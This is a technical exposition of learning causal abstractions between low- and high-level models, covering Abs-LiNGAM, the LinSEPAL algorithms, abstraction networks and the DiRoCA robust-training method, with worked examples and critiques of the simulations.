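s_j = (I − W(j, j))⁻¹ t_j.

The entries of s_j state how much Y_j changes when the noise of each variable in its block rises by 1, including effects that pass through other variables in the block. Given the right causal order, the map is an abstraction if and only if

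W(i, j) s_j = m_ij t_i

for every pair of blocks with i before j, where m_ij is the high-level coefficient of Y_i in the equation for Y_j.

Each row of the equation describes one low-level variable in block i. The left side is the change in Y_j in the low-level model when an intervention raises that variable by one unit and holds the other groups fixed. In the high-level model, the same intervention raises Y_i by the variable's weight in t_i, which changes Y_j by m_ij times that weight. The condition is necessary because an intervention can change any one variable in a group while fixing the others. It is sufficient because, once every row holds, the only other contribution to Y_j is the noise of its own block, weighted by s_j, which becomes the high-level noise term.

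The condition requires each variable in block i to have an effect on Y_j proportional to its weight in Y_i. An intervention on Y_i sets the whole block and overrides the coefficients within it, so they don't appear in the condition.

**Dropping a middle variable.** Take X₁ → X₂ → X₃ with coefficients 2 and 0.5, and keep only X₁ and X₃. Substituting the equation for X₂ into the one for X₃ gives

X₃ = 0.5(2X₁ + E₂) + E₃ = X₁ + 0.5E₂ + E₃.

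The high-level coefficient is 1 and the noise is 0.5E₂ + E₃. In the formula, the second block is (X₂, X₃) with t = (0, 1) and s = (0.5, 1). X₁ directly affects only X₂, with a coefficient of 2, so the left side is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The map works only if nobody intervenes on X₂, since X₂ affects X₃. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that intervening on a dropped variable does not break the map if that variable affects no other variable in the model.

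Suppose X₁ affects X₂ with coefficient 2 and X₃ with coefficient 0.5, and define Y₁ = X₁ and Y₂ = X₂ + X₃. Then Y₁ affects Y₂ with coefficient 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. If X₂ also affects X₃ with coefficient 1, a unit increase in X₂ adds 1 to Y₂ directly and 1 through X₃. The total effects of X₂ and X₃ on Y₂ are then s = (2, 1), and the high-level coefficient becomes 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5.

Now let Y₁ = X₁ + X₂, and let X₁ and X₂ affect X₃ with coefficients 1 and 2. The left side of the condition is (1, 2) and the right side is m(1, 1), so no m works. The intervention do(X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0) raises X₃ by 1, and do(X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1) raises it by 2. Both set Y₁ to 1, so no function of Y₁ can predict both results.

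The cholesterol example has the same problem. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) calls such effects "ambiguous", a term from Spirtes and Scheines, and points out a further ambiguity. Setting a total could mean fixing each part and cutting it off from its causes, or forcing the parts to add up to that total while their causes still influence them. Defining an intervention on an aggregate therefore requires stating how its parts change.

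Sometimes a different map solves the problem. In the last example, Y₁ = X₁ + 2X₂ satisfies the condition with m = 1. But suppose the two causes also affect a fourth variable, X₄, with coefficients 2 and 1. X₃ requires weights in the ratio 1:2 and X₄ requires 2:1, so no single weighted sum works for both. We could keep X₁ and X₂ separate, or we could merge both the causes and the effects. A unit increase in either cause raises X₃ + X₄ by 3, so X₁ + X₂ affects X₃ + X₄ with a coefficient of exactly 3.

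Rubenstein and colleagues had already proved a special case of this. If one set of variables affects another linearly, and every cause has the same total effect a, then the average of the causes and the average of the effects form an exact high-level model. They give the model's coefficient as a/m, where m is the number of effects, but this omits a factor of n, the number of causes. In the example above, a = 3 and m = n = 2. Raising both causes by 1 raises both effects by 3, so the coefficient between the averages is 3, whereas a/m would give 1.5.

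If a group has five relevant variables and affects one other high-level variable, the condition requires four ratios to be exactly right. A low-level model with arbitrary coefficients almost never satisfies this for a map fixed in advance, so a linear abstraction will probably be approximate in practice.

### How Abs-LiNGAM works

Causal discovery means inferring a causal graph from data. LiNGAM stands for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, and DirectLiNGAM is a discovery algorithm from 2011 for such models. It gets slow when there are many variables. Abs-LiNGAM uses the high-level model to narrow the search. It takes a large dataset of low-level samples and a small dataset of paired ones, all observational, and works as follows:

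1. Estimate T by least squares from the pairs, choosing the matrix that makes the sum of ‖Tᵀx − y‖² as small as possible. Set entries below a small threshold to zero. The entries that survive define the groups.
2. Apply the estimated map to every low-level sample. This turns thousands of low-level samples into thousands of high-level ones. Run DirectLiNGAM on them to learn the high-level graph and its coefficients.
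3. Look for pairs of high-level variables with no directed path from Y_i to Y_j. For each such pair, forbid every path from Y_i's relevant variables to Y_j's.
4. Run DirectLiNGAM on the low-level data, subject to these prohibitions.

Because of the first step, the method needs about as many pairs as there are low-level variables. Each column of T has one unknown weight per low-level variable, and each pair gives one equation for those weights. With 40 low-level variables, 39 pairs leave infinitely many exact solutions, while 40 pairs without measurement error normally determine the weights. The regression needs no interventions, because it only recovers how the second laboratory computes its variables from the first laboratory's.

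*Unsupervised Causal Abstraction* notes that without any high-level information, several causally consistent abstractions typically exist, so the learner needs extra constraints to select one. D'Acunto and colleagues address the intermediate case, where data from both levels is available but unpaired.

The second step relies on observational consistency. If T is an exact abstraction, mapping low-level samples through T gives the same distribution as sampling from the high-level model, so a few dozen pairs can replace thousands of high-level measurements.

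If the high-level graph has no path from Y₁ to Y₂, there are no low-level paths from Y₁'s group to Y₂'s group, whereas a high-level path shows only that some low-level paths exist, not which ones. Since the high-level graph has no cycles, paths between any two groups are ruled out in at least one direction.

### Where the noise must be non-Gaussian

The regression in step 1 works with any noise distribution. Steps 2 and 4 need non-Gaussian noise because they must distinguish causes from effects without interventions.

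Suppose Y₂ = Y₁ + U₂, where Y₁ and U₂ are independent and both exponentially distributed with mean 1. If we regress Y₂ on Y₁, the residual is U₂, which is independent of Y₁. If we regress Y₁ on Y₂, the slope is 0.5 and the residual is 0.5(Y₁ − U₂). Because Y₁ and U₂ can't be negative, this residual must be near 0 when Y₂ is near 0, but it can be anywhere between −2 and 2 when Y₂ is 4. It therefore depends on Y₂, which shows that Y₂ isn't the cause. If the variables were Gaussian, the residual would be independent of the predictor in both regressions, and both directions would fit equally well. DirectLiNGAM uses this kind of dependence to find a variable that no other variable causes, then removes its influence and repeats the search on the rest.

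Abstraction can weaken this signal. The noise of a high-level variable is a weighted sum of the noise terms in its block, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a Gaussian distribution. An exponential variable has a skewness of 2, but an equally weighted sum of ten independent ones has a skewness of 0.63. Large blocks may therefore need many more low-level samples in step 2.

The same dependence can reveal a bad map. In the example with coefficients 1 and 2, suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent with the same exponential distribution. Regressing X₃ on the total gives a slope of 1.5 and a residual of 0.5(X₂ − X₁) + E₃, again up to a constant. The residual's spread grows with the total, so testing whether the two are independent would detect the problem in a large enough sample. With Gaussian noise, the test would not detect the problem in observational data, though the model would still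 be off by 0.5 for a unit change in either part. Abs-LiNGAM doesn't include such a test, but it would be easy to add after step 2.

Skipping it can cause real effects to be missed. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) warns that a graph discovered from aggregated variables has no guaranteed relation to the graph of the original ones. Suppose each unit of LDL raises the risk of heart disease by 1, each unit of HDL lowers it by 1, and the two are independent with equal variance. Their sum is then uncorrelated with the risk, and the learned high-level graph would have no arrow between them. Step 3 would rule out both real effects, and step 4 could not find them with any amount of data.

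### Simulations against DirectLiNGAM

Massidda and colleagues tested the method on simulated models. They drew a random high-level model and a random map, then constructed a low-level model that satisfied the coefficient condition exactly. For each variable in a source block, they chose random coefficients into the target block and scaled them to give the required total effect. At least half of each block's variables were relevant, the noise was exponential, and an extra block contained variables that the map ignored.

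The table compares Abs-LiNGAM with DirectLiNGAM run directly on the low-level data. Each row averages 30 runs with 15,000 low-level samples. Accuracy is the area under the ROC curve for the low-level graph, which is the probability that a randomly chosen real arrow scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Low-level variables | High-level variables | Pairs | Accuracy, Abs-LiNGAM | Accuracy, DirectLiNGAM | Seconds, Abs-LiNGAM | Seconds, DirectLiNGAM |
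|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–50 | 5 | 150 | 0.965 ± 0.066 | 0.977 ± 0.011 | 42 | 61 |
| 50–100 | 10 | 270 | 0.963 ± 0.043 | 0.968 ± 0.025 | 179 | 394 |
| 100–150 | 10 | 270 | 0.927 ± 0.070 | 0.928 ± 0.061 | 748 | 1,608 |

Abs-LiNGAM cut DirectLiNGAM's running time by 31% on the smallest models and by a little over half on the larger ones, with almost the same average accuracy. Even a version given the true map and the true high-level model had accuracies of 0.977, 0.969 and 0.927, practically the same as DirectLiNGAM. Perhaps the high-level knowledge didn't improve accuracy in these tests because 15,000 samples were already enough to find most of the arrows.

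The results on small models show the risk of a wrong prohibition. The precision of Abs-LiNGAM (the share of its arrows that are real) had a spread of 0.123 between runs, compared with 0.013 for DirectLiNGAM. A few runs evidently went badly wrong. When Massidda and colleagues repeated step 2 on two or more random subsets of the data and combined the graphs, the spread on the small models fell to 0.015. Using ten subsets added only about four seconds, since the final low-level search takes most of the time. On the largest models, the version given the true map and high-level model had a spread of 0.117 in precision, so errors in the learned map can't be the main cause of the spread there.

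With too few pairs, Abs-LiNGAM forbade many real paths and did much worse than DirectLiNGAM.

These conditions are favourable because every simulated low-level model had an exact linear abstraction, which a real system will rarely have. Massidda and colleagues report no test on real data. The main comparison also concerns the low-level graph, which somebody who only wants the map and a high-level model doesn't need. They can stop after step 2 and avoid the slow part. The quality of the regression matters most to them, and halving the run time of step 4 makes no difference.

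### When the measurements are noisy

In the main simulations, y is exactly Tᵀx, so regression recovers T almost perfectly given enough pairs. In a preliminary experiment, Massidda and colleagues added Gaussian measurement error to the high-level variables, using 150 pairs and 25 to 50 low-level variables. The regression then gives small non-zero weights to variables that should have zero weight. If these weights exceed the threshold, one low-level variable appears to belong to several high-level ones, and the groups overlap.

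A higher threshold removes some false weights but may also remove real ones. Massidda and colleagues instead use the theorem that groups can't overlap. For each low-level variable, they keep only the largest weight in its row of T, if it exceeds the threshold. They found it helpful to then re-estimate the weights within the selected groups. Felekis and colleagues include a noise-free and a noisy variant of Abs-LiNGAM among the baselines for DiRoCA.

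The standard error of each weight gives a rough idea of how many pairs one might need. If the low-level variables are independent and have variance 1, this error is about σ/√(n − d), where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement error, n is the number of pairs and d is the number of low-level variables. For σ = 1 and 40 variables, the standard error is about 0.1 with 150 pairs and about 0.3 with 50. A real weight of 0.5 would be easy to detect with 150 pairs but could easily be missed with 50. The errors are larger when the low-level variables are correlated, as they normally are in a causal model.

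Measurement error at the low level is worse, because more pairs don't remove the bias it causes. If the error in X₁ has the same variance as X₁, and Y₁ depends on X₁ alone, the regression gives half the true weight even with unlimited data. When X₁ is correlated with neighbouring variables, the regression also shifts some of its weight to them, which can put irrelevant variables into the group. A laboratory that can afford to improve only one set of instruments before collecting pairs should usually improve the low-level ones.

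## Learn a linear map without interventions or paired samples

Suppose both laboratories have finished their studies, which used different people and no interventions. The samples aren't paired, so we can't fit a map by regression. Nobody knows either model's graph, mechanisms or noise. We have only one observational distribution per level, and the task is to find a linear map that turns one into the other. D'Acunto and colleagues describe two scientists who study a city, one street by street and the other from above, and want to link their models without fully sharing either. If the data are Gaussian with mean zero, the scientists only need to exchange covariance matrices.

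A small example will help. Let X₁ affect X₃ with coefficient 0.6 and X₂ affect X₄ with coefficient 0.8. X₁ and X₂ are independent, and all four variables have mean 0 and variance 1. The true map is

Y₁ = 0.6X₁ + 0.8X₂ and Y₂ = 0.71(X₃ + X₄),

where 0.71 stands for 1/√2. Raising X₁ by 1 raises Y₁ by 0.6 and Y₂ by 0.42, and raising X₂ by 1 raises them by 0.8 and 0.57. The ratio is the same both times, so the map is an exact abstraction in which Y₁ affects Y₂ with coefficient 0.71.

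### The semantic embedding principle

D'Acunto and colleagues require every abstraction map to have an embedding, which maps high-level states back to low-level ones. Embedding a high-level state and then abstracting it must return the same state. They call this requirement the semantic embedding principle.

Let V be a matrix with a row for each low-level variable and a column for each high-level one. The abstraction is y = Vᵀx, and the chosen embedding is x = Vy. Embedding and then abstracting multiplies y by VᵀV, which returns every y unchanged exactly when VᵀV = I. The columns of V are the rows of the abstraction map Vᵀ, so this condition is the orthonormality constraint that prevents collapse. The matrices that satisfy it form a curved surface called the Stiefel manifold.

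In the example, the embedding sends (y₁, y₂) to (0.6y₁, 0.8y₁, 0.71y₂, 0.71y₂). Abstracting the result returns y₁, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The embedded distribution occupies a two-dimensional plane in the four-dimensional space of low-level states, which is why the high-level distribution is said to lie on a subspace of the low-level one. Abstracting first and then embedding loses information. For instance, X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0 give Y₁ = 0.6, which embeds as X₁ = 0.36 and X₂ = 0.48.

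The principle alone is much weaker than orthonormality. The map to total cholesterol isn't orthonormal, but it satisfies the principle because we can embed a total by splitting it evenly between LDL and HDL. Orthonormality comes from also using the same matrix in both directions. D'Acunto and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that it preserves the geometry of the high-level space and keeps the optimisation numerically stable.

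Massidda and colleagues showed that the low-level variables must form separate groups in an exact linear abstraction. When they do, no two columns have a non-zero entry in the same row, so the columns are automatically at right angles. The constraint then only requires the squared weights in each group to add up to 1.

### Matching two covariance matrices

Write Σ_low and Σ_high for the two covariance matrices. The mapped low-level data have covariance VᵀΣ_low V. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the high-level distribution from the mapped one is, apart from a factor of ½ and a constant,

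Tr[(VᵀΣ_low V)⁻¹ Σ_high] + log det(VᵀΣ_low V).

For a single high-level variable with variance s and mapped variance m, restoring the constant gives s/m − log(s/m) − 1, which is zero only when m = s. If s = 1, the value is 0.19 for m = 2 and 0.31 for m = 0.5. The divergence is finite as long as both covariance matrices have full rank.

The problem is nonconvex. The maps V and −V are equally good, but their midpoint is the zero matrix, which maps everything to zero. The algorithms therefore need many random starting points.

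The other input is a matrix B of zeros and ones that records what is known about the variable map. It has a 1 wherever a low-level variable might belong to a high-level one. Each row contains a single 1 if the map is fully known, but a variable's row contains several if experts disagree about where it belongs.

### A feasibility check

Before searching, it is worth testing whether any orthonormal map could work. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are the variances along the principal axes of the data. Under an orthonormal map, each high-level eigenvalue is the variance of a weighted sum of low-level variables whose squared weights add up to 1. That variance is a weighted average of the low-level eigenvalues, so it lies between the smallest and the largest. When the low-level eigenvalues are 4, 2 and 1, no orthonormal map can produce a high-level eigenvalue of 5.

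The limits are tighter with two high-level variables. Their map selects a plane in the three-dimensional space, and every plane contains a direction perpendicular to the axis with variance 4. The variance in that direction is at most 2, so the smaller high-level eigenvalue is at most 2. The same argument with the axis of variance 1 shows that the larger one is at least 2. Eigenvalues of 3 and 1.5 are possible, and projecting onto the plane perpendicular to (0.65, 0.5, 0.58) produces them. Eigenvalues of 3 and 2.5 are impossible because the smaller one exceeds 2, even though both are between 1 and 4.

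D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2025), in *The Causal Abstraction Network*, state the general condition, known as interlacing. With ℓ low-level eigenvalues λ and h high-level eigenvalues κ, both in ascending order, an orthonormal map requires

λ_i ≤ κ_i ≤ λ_(i+ℓ−h) for every i from 1 to h.

The check can pass even when no map with separate groups exists. Suppose the three low-level variables are independent, with variances 4, 2 and 1. Two groups must cover them, so one group has a single variable. That variable's weight is 1 or −1, so one high-level eigenvalue must be exactly 4, 2 or 1. High-level eigenvalues of 3 and 1.5 are therefore impossible. If the groups are known, a sharper check is to compare each high-level variance with the eigenvalues of its own group's covariance matrix.

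Failing the check doesn't rule out an abstraction either. If LDL and HDL are independent and both have variance 1, total cholesterol has variance 2, while both low-level eigenvalues are 1. The correct map therefore fails the check because of its scale. Rescaling every variable to variance 1 doesn't reliably fix this. If LDL and HDL had a correlation of 0.5, the rescaled total would give each a weight of 0.58, and the squared weights would add up to 0.67 rather than 1.

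### Three algorithms

D'Acunto and colleagues developed three algorithms for the Gaussian problem. Their names are all variants of LinSEPAL, which stands for "linear semantic embedding principle abstraction learner".

LinSEPAL-ADMM minimises the divergence plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of all weights that B rules out. This penalty pushes small weights to exactly zero. The algorithm keeps two copies of the ruled-out weights. One copy is part of an orthonormal matrix, which a conjugate-gradient search updates by moving along the Stiefel manifold. The other copy doesn't have to be orthonormal. In each round, the algorithm moves each of its entries toward zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. A running total of the differences between the copies forces them together. D'Acunto and colleagues know of no proof that this scheme converges on a manifold.

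LinSEPAL-PG minimises the same penalised loss with a single copy. It finds the best direction tangent to the manifold, takes a step, and then returns to the manifold. For example, if a column is (1, 0), the tangent direction is (0, 1). A step of 0.5 leads to (1, 0.5), which has length 1.12, and dividing by this length gives (0.89, 0.45). With several columns, a QR decomposition returns each column to length 1 and makes the columns perpendicular again. This algorithm does have a convergence guarantee, but only to a point where no small step lowers the loss, which may not be the best map.

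When knowledge is partial, the penalty doesn't always prevent groups from overlapping. If B allows a variable to belong to two groups, the penalty applies to neither of its two weights, so both can end up non-zero. The penalty also biases the weights that remain.

CLinSEPAL (the C stands for "constructive") has no penalty and writes the map as the entry-by-entry product of B, a selection matrix S and a weight matrix V, so every weight that B rules out is zero from the start. S must assign each low-level variable to exactly one high-level variable, and each high-level variable must receive at least one. The algorithm alternates between updating V and S, each time replacing the divergence with a simple quadratic approximation. It enforces the constraints through separate copies, which it sets in each round to the nearest orthonormal matrix and the nearest valid assignment before pulling the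 product towards them. With full knowledge, S equals B and only the weights are left to learn.

### Simulated maps and brain recordings

In the first simulations, D'Acunto and colleagues gave the algorithms the correct groups. They used 12 low-level variables and two, four or six high-level ones, with 30 random true maps for each size. They ran each algorithm from 50 starting points per map and kept the result with the lowest divergence. All three algorithms returned maps with the right groups, as expected given that the groups were an input. All three also matched the high-level covariance well.

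With two high-level variables, however, the learned weights were far from the true ones. They got closer as the number of high-level variables rose, because more variables give more equations to constrain the weights. Two high-level variables give five equations (two unit lengths, two variances and one covariance) for 12 weights, so infinitely many maps can fit perfectly. Four high-level variables give 14 equations and six give 27.

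The distance that D'Acunto and colleagues report can also understate the error, because it compares the absolute values of the weights. Ignoring the overall sign is reasonable, since the data can't determine it. But the distance also ignores the weights' relative signs, so it treats 0.6X₁ − 0.8X₂ as a perfect estimate of 0.6X₁ + 0.8X₂.

To test partial knowledge, D'Acunto and colleagues used four low-level and two high-level variables and hid which group one, two or three of the low-level variables belonged to. They again used 30 true maps with 30 starting points each, and considered an algorithm unreliable if fewer than 90% of its maps had separate groups. With one variable hidden, all three algorithms did well. With two hidden, LinSEPAL-PG fell below the threshold. With three hidden, they report success only for CLinSEPAL, whose weights were slightly further from the truth than before.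 But at this size there are at most seven ways to assign the three variables, so one could run the full-knowledge version on each.

The brain experiment used resting-state scans from the Human Connectome Project, a public dataset of brain recordings. The low-level variables were 45 regions of one adult's brain, 44 in the left hemisphere plus the vermis, which lies between the hemispheres. D'Acunto and colleagues generated the coarse data from a known orthonormal map.

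In one scenario, the coarse model had 14 larger regions, and CLinSEPAL recovered the map when given the correct groups. In the other, the coarse model had eight functional networks, such as the motor and visual networks. Studies disagree about which regions belong to which network, so the algorithm received several possible networks for some regions. When there were few such options, it found the right groups and came close to the true weights. With more, it put some regions in the wrong network. By the same count as before, there are 119 equations for 45 weights in the first scenario but only 44 equations for 45 weights in the second, so the second may have been slightly underdetermined even with the right groups.

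The true map was orthonormal by design, so the experiment can't show whether real coarse recordings fit that constraint. Plain averages of regional signals, for example, would not fit it. I'd count this as a simulation with a realistic low-level covariance matrix rather than a test on real data from both levels.

### Networks of models

Neuroscientists use many brain atlases, so there may be ten models to connect instead of two. *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (D'Acunto and Battiloro, 2025) proposed treating such models as the nodes of a network, with maps that carry distributions between them. *Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2026) shows how to learn these maps for Gaussian models. An edge joins two models if the coarser one is an abstraction of the finer one, and the learner must find both the edges and their maps.

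The loss is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences over all candidate edges. Each edge's matrix appears only in that edge's term, so the learner can solve for each matrix separately. The joint gradient method couldn't split its problem this way because several squares shared the same value map.

A network is consistent if going from any model to a finer neighbour and back returns the original distribution. Orthonormal maps ensure this, and composing two of them gives another orthonormal map. If one map takes 45 regions to 14 and another takes those 14 to 4, their composition takes 45 to 4, so no third map has to be fitted. But this definition doesn't require different routes to agree, so a route through 14 anatomical regions could give a different map to the coarsest model than a route through eight functional networks.

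A global section is a stronger form of agreement that assigns a distribution to every model so that the distributions are consistent along every edge. In these networks, each finer distribution must then be exactly the embedding of the coarser one, and all the covariance matrices must have the same non-zero eigenvalues. The finer models therefore have more variables but no additional variation. In the small example, X₁ and X₂ would both be multiples of Y₁ and so perfectly correlated. Some network shapes have no global section.

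The covariance matrices in a global section don't have full rank, so the three earlier algorithms can't handle them. D'Acunto and colleagues introduce a method called SPECTRAL that can. It doesn't minimise the divergence. Instead, it looks directly for an orthonormal V with the known groups that satisfies

VᵀΣ_low V = Σ_high.

Rescaling both sides by the principal axes turns this equation into a second orthonormality condition, on a matrix T that depends linearly on V. Each iteration has three steps:

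1. Solve a linear system for the weights that B allows.
2. Find the nearest orthonormal matrix to V.
3. Find the nearest orthonormal matrix to T.

As in LinSEPAL-ADMM, running totals of the differences push the copies together. Every step has an exact formula, and the computation per iteration grows with the cube of the number of low-level variables. The earlier algorithms need several inner iterations with the same cubic scaling for each update of V. On the same simulations with 12 low-level variables, SPECTRAL was about as accurate as they were, so its advantages are that it needs less computation per iteration and can use covariance matrices without full rank. Unlike CLinSEPAL, it requires complete knowledge of the groups. Its objective is convex, unlike the earlier ones, but the orthonormality constraints are still non-convex, so SPECTRAL also needs many starting points.

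The search avoids fitting a map for every pair of models. It sorts the models by size, discards pairs that fail the interlacing check, and starts with pairs adjacent in size. When two maps it has found can be composed, it skips the pair that their composition connects. In a chain of ten models, nine successful fits therefore cover all 45 pairs.

D'Acunto and colleagues tested the search on ten models with between 2 and 20 variables, arranged as a chain, a star or a tree. They generated 30 global sections for each shape. The search never reported an abstraction where there was none. With 10 starting points per pair, it missed some real abstractions, but with 100 it found nearly all of them. All 45 pairs passed the interlacing check, so the check didn't help.

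These data are easier to work with than real data. If X₁ = 0.6Y₁ and X₂ = 0.8Y₁, the weights can be read from the standard deviations of X₁ and X₂, so given the groups, the covariance matrices determine the map up to signs. The test also used distributions that fit together exactly, and the search accepted an edge when the remaining mismatch fell below 0.001. A variance estimated from 200 samples has a relative error of about 0.1, and reducing that error to 0.001 would take about two million samples. Real data would therefore require a looser tolerance, and the search might then accept false edges, which it did not do in the test. D'Acunto and colleagues acknowledge that real-world applications are still largely lacking.

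### Where the causal claim comes from

The algorithms match two observational covariance matrices, and would do the same even if no causal model had generated the data. The claim that the learned map is a causal abstraction therefore rests on the assumption that a true constructive abstraction connects the two models and that the algorithms have found it. The true abstraction is interventionally consistent by definition, and D'Acunto and colleagues say that only finding it guarantees consistency.

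The method depends mostly on knowing the groups. In the small example, Y₁ and Y₂ both have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.71. Exchanging the two labels leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, so the swapped map also has zero divergence. If we then set X₁ = 0.6 and X₂ = 0.8, the swapped map translates this intervention into do(Y₂ = 1). Y₁ causes Y₂ in the high-level model, so setting Y₂ should leave the mean of Y₁ at 0. But in the low-level model, the mean of the quantity that the swapped map labels Y₁ rises to 0.71. Only B rules this map out, because it assigns X₁ and X₂ to Y₁.

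Even the right groups may not be enough. Consider the map

Y₁ = 0.68X₁ + 0.73X₂ and Y₂ = 0.68X₃ + 0.73X₄.

This map has the correct groups, is orthonormal up to rounding, and gives the same variances and covariance as the true map, so no algorithm in this family has a basis for choosing between them. But it isn't an abstraction, because raising Y₁ by 1 raises Y₂ by 0.6 if done through X₁ alone and by 0.8 if done through X₂ alone, while the high-level model predicts 0.71 in both cases. D'Acunto and colleagues accept that prior knowledge of the groups can guarantee only the structural part of interventional consistency. An experiment that sets X₁ to 1 and X₂ to 0 would expose the wrong weights, because Y₂ would rise by 0.41 rather than the 0.48 that the high-level model predicts.

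## Make the map robust to changes in the noise

A change in the noise can also reveal that a map has the wrong weights. Suppose the two models describe a second hospital, where X₁ has variance 4 instead of 1. The true map gives Y₁ a variance of 0.36 × 4 + 0.64 = 2.08, while the map with weights 0.68 and 0.73 gives 2.38. The two maps were indistinguishable at the first hospital. The mechanisms are the same at both hospitals, and only the distribution of X₁'s noise term differs. A model's environment is the joint distribution of its noise terms.

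### From one environment to all of them

Rubenstein and colleagues' exact transformation has to hold for only one environment at each level. Beckers and Halpern define the other extreme, a uniform transformation, in which every low-level environment must have a high-level environment that makes the transformation exact. They prove that the same function then translates low-level noise into high-level noise in every environment, provided the list of interventions is countable.

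Felekis and colleagues argue that learning a uniform abstraction is impossible in practice because it would require data from an unlimited number of environments. Their method, DiRoCA (ICML 2026), requires consistency only over a limited set of plausible environments. A radius ε controls the size of the set, and setting ε = 0 reduces it to the single environment.

### How DiRoCA trains the map

DiRoCA assumes additive noise, so each variable is a function of its direct causes plus a noise term. Training works as follows:

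1. Recover the noise by subtracting each variable's predicted value from its observed one. If X₃ = 0.6X₁ + noise, a patient with X₁ = 2 and X₃ = 1.5 has a noise value of 0.3. If nobody knows the mechanisms, estimate them first by regressing each variable on its direct causes.
2. Around the recovered noise at each level, draw a ball that contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance of ε. The distance here is the root mean square of how far probability has to move. A radius of 0.1 allows a shift of 0.1 in every row of noise, or a shift of 1 in one row out of 100.
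3. Change the noise at both levels by gradient ascent to make the abstraction error larger. If the change goes beyond the radius, scale it back. This step plays the part of an adversary.
4. Change the map by gradient descent to make the error smaller, and return to step 3.

In symbols, the learner solves

min over T, max over Θ_low and Θ_high, of the average over ι of ‖Z(ι) + TΘ_low − Θ_high‖².

T is the matrix of the linear map, with one row for each high-level variable. Z(ι) is the mismatch under intervention ι before any change to the noise, with one column per sample. The matrices Θ contain the adversary's changes, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each Θ must satisfy ‖Θ‖ ≤ r = ε√N, where N is the number of samples. The same matrices apply to every intervention.

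In this general version, a change to one variable doesn't pass through the mechanisms to the variables it causes. If the adversary raises somebody's smoking, their tar stays the same, so the method protects against something closer to measurement error than to a new population of smokers. The version for linear models does pass each change through.

If the noise is Gaussian, the adversary can change means and covariances instead of individual rows. The squared distance between two Gaussian distributions has a closed form,

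‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½),

which for a single variable is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. With a radius of 0.5, the adversary could move a noise term from mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1.4, since 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25.

### The worst-case bound

The triangle inequality limits how much damage the adversary can do under one intervention:

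‖Z + TΘ_low − Θ_high‖ ≤ ‖Z‖ + ‖TΘ_low‖ + ‖Θ_high‖ ≤ ‖Z‖ + r_low‖T‖₂ + r_high.

Here ‖T‖₂ is the largest factor by which T can stretch any vector. Squaring the right side and averaging over interventions gives the guarantee that Felekis and colleagues prove. This guarantee can be loose, because the worst change for one intervention need not be the worst for another, and because T may not stretch in the direction of the mismatch.

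The bound contains a penalty on large weights, and this has an awkward consequence. Suppose there is one intervention and one variable at each level, y = x holds exactly in every row, and x has a root mean square of 1. For a map y = tx with t between 0 and 1, the worst-case error per sample is

(1 − t + ε_low t + ε_high)².

If ε_low is below 1, the best choice is t = 1, the right map. If it is above 1, the best choice is t = 0, a map that ignores x.

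So a very large radius leads to an empty map. In the example, the learner drops the map y = x even though it is a uniform abstraction, which conflicts with Felekis and colleagues' description of this limit as an approximation to one. The two notions differ because in a uniform transformation the high-level environment changes with the low-level one, whereas DiRoCA's adversary can change each separately, and no map can match the two environments under all such changes.

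### How large the radius should be

Felekis and colleagues also give a theorem for choosing ε. The true environments lie inside the ball with a chosen probability if the radius at each level is at least a constant times N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d, which must be greater than 2, is the number of noise variables at that level. Halving the radius then takes 2^d times as many samples, which is 64 times for six variables and about 10⁹²⁵ times for an image with 3,072 pixel values. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), the source of the theorem's main ingredient, calls this curse of dimensionality fundamental, but adds that a much smaller radius often preserves the performance guarantee. For Gaussian noise, the radius shrinks as N^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many samples.

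For one to three noise variables, the theorem's rate is too fast. For example, a single noise term might be 0 or 1 with equal probability. If 51% of the recovered values are 1, then 1% of the probability has to move a distance of 1, so the root-mean-square distance is √0.01 = 0.1. This distance is the square root of the error in the proportion, which shrinks as N^(−1/2), so the distance shrinks only as N^(−1/4), slower than the theorem's rate of N^(−1/2).

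A bigger problem is that the ball's radius in the theorem allows only for sampling error in the environment that produced the data. The second hospital's environment may be any distance from that one, and data from more patients at the first hospital won't reduce the distance. Protecting against a shift requires some idea of its size, for example from comparing the noise recovered in different years or at different sites.

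The constants in the theorem are unknown as well. Felekis and colleagues set them to 1 for their linear tests and raised one to between 10 and 1,000 for the other tests. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) warns that the coverage guarantee does not follow if the radius is chosen heuristically. For the image data below, the formula with these constants gives a radius of about 1 for any realistic number of images. The reported radius is 61.69, so it must include some other scaling.

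According to *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020), people often choose the radius by cross-validation. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) compares radii chosen this way, or with a single holdout set, against the best possible radius, which one can't know in a real application. For DiRoCA, the held-out data would have to come from a different environment, because otherwise cross-validation wouldn't test the map under a shift.

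### Tests with added noise

The synthetic tests use a continuous version of the smoking example, called SLC, and the six-variable lung cancer simulation, which has a linear version, LiLUCAS, and a nonlinear one, nLUCAS. To imitate a new environment, Felekis and colleagues corrupt the test data at both levels with what they call an outlier fraction α:

corrupted data = (1 − α) × clean data + α × (clean data + noise).

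The formula simplifies to clean data + α × noise, so every sample gets noise and α only scales it, although the name suggests that α is the fraction of samples that are outliers. With α = 0.2 and noise of standard deviation 5, all samples get noise of standard deviation 1, whereas a true mixture would leave 80% of them unchanged. The formula and a true mixture agree at α = 1, but the curves for intermediate values repeat the separate test in which the noise level varies. They don't show how well the methods work when a few samples are outliers.

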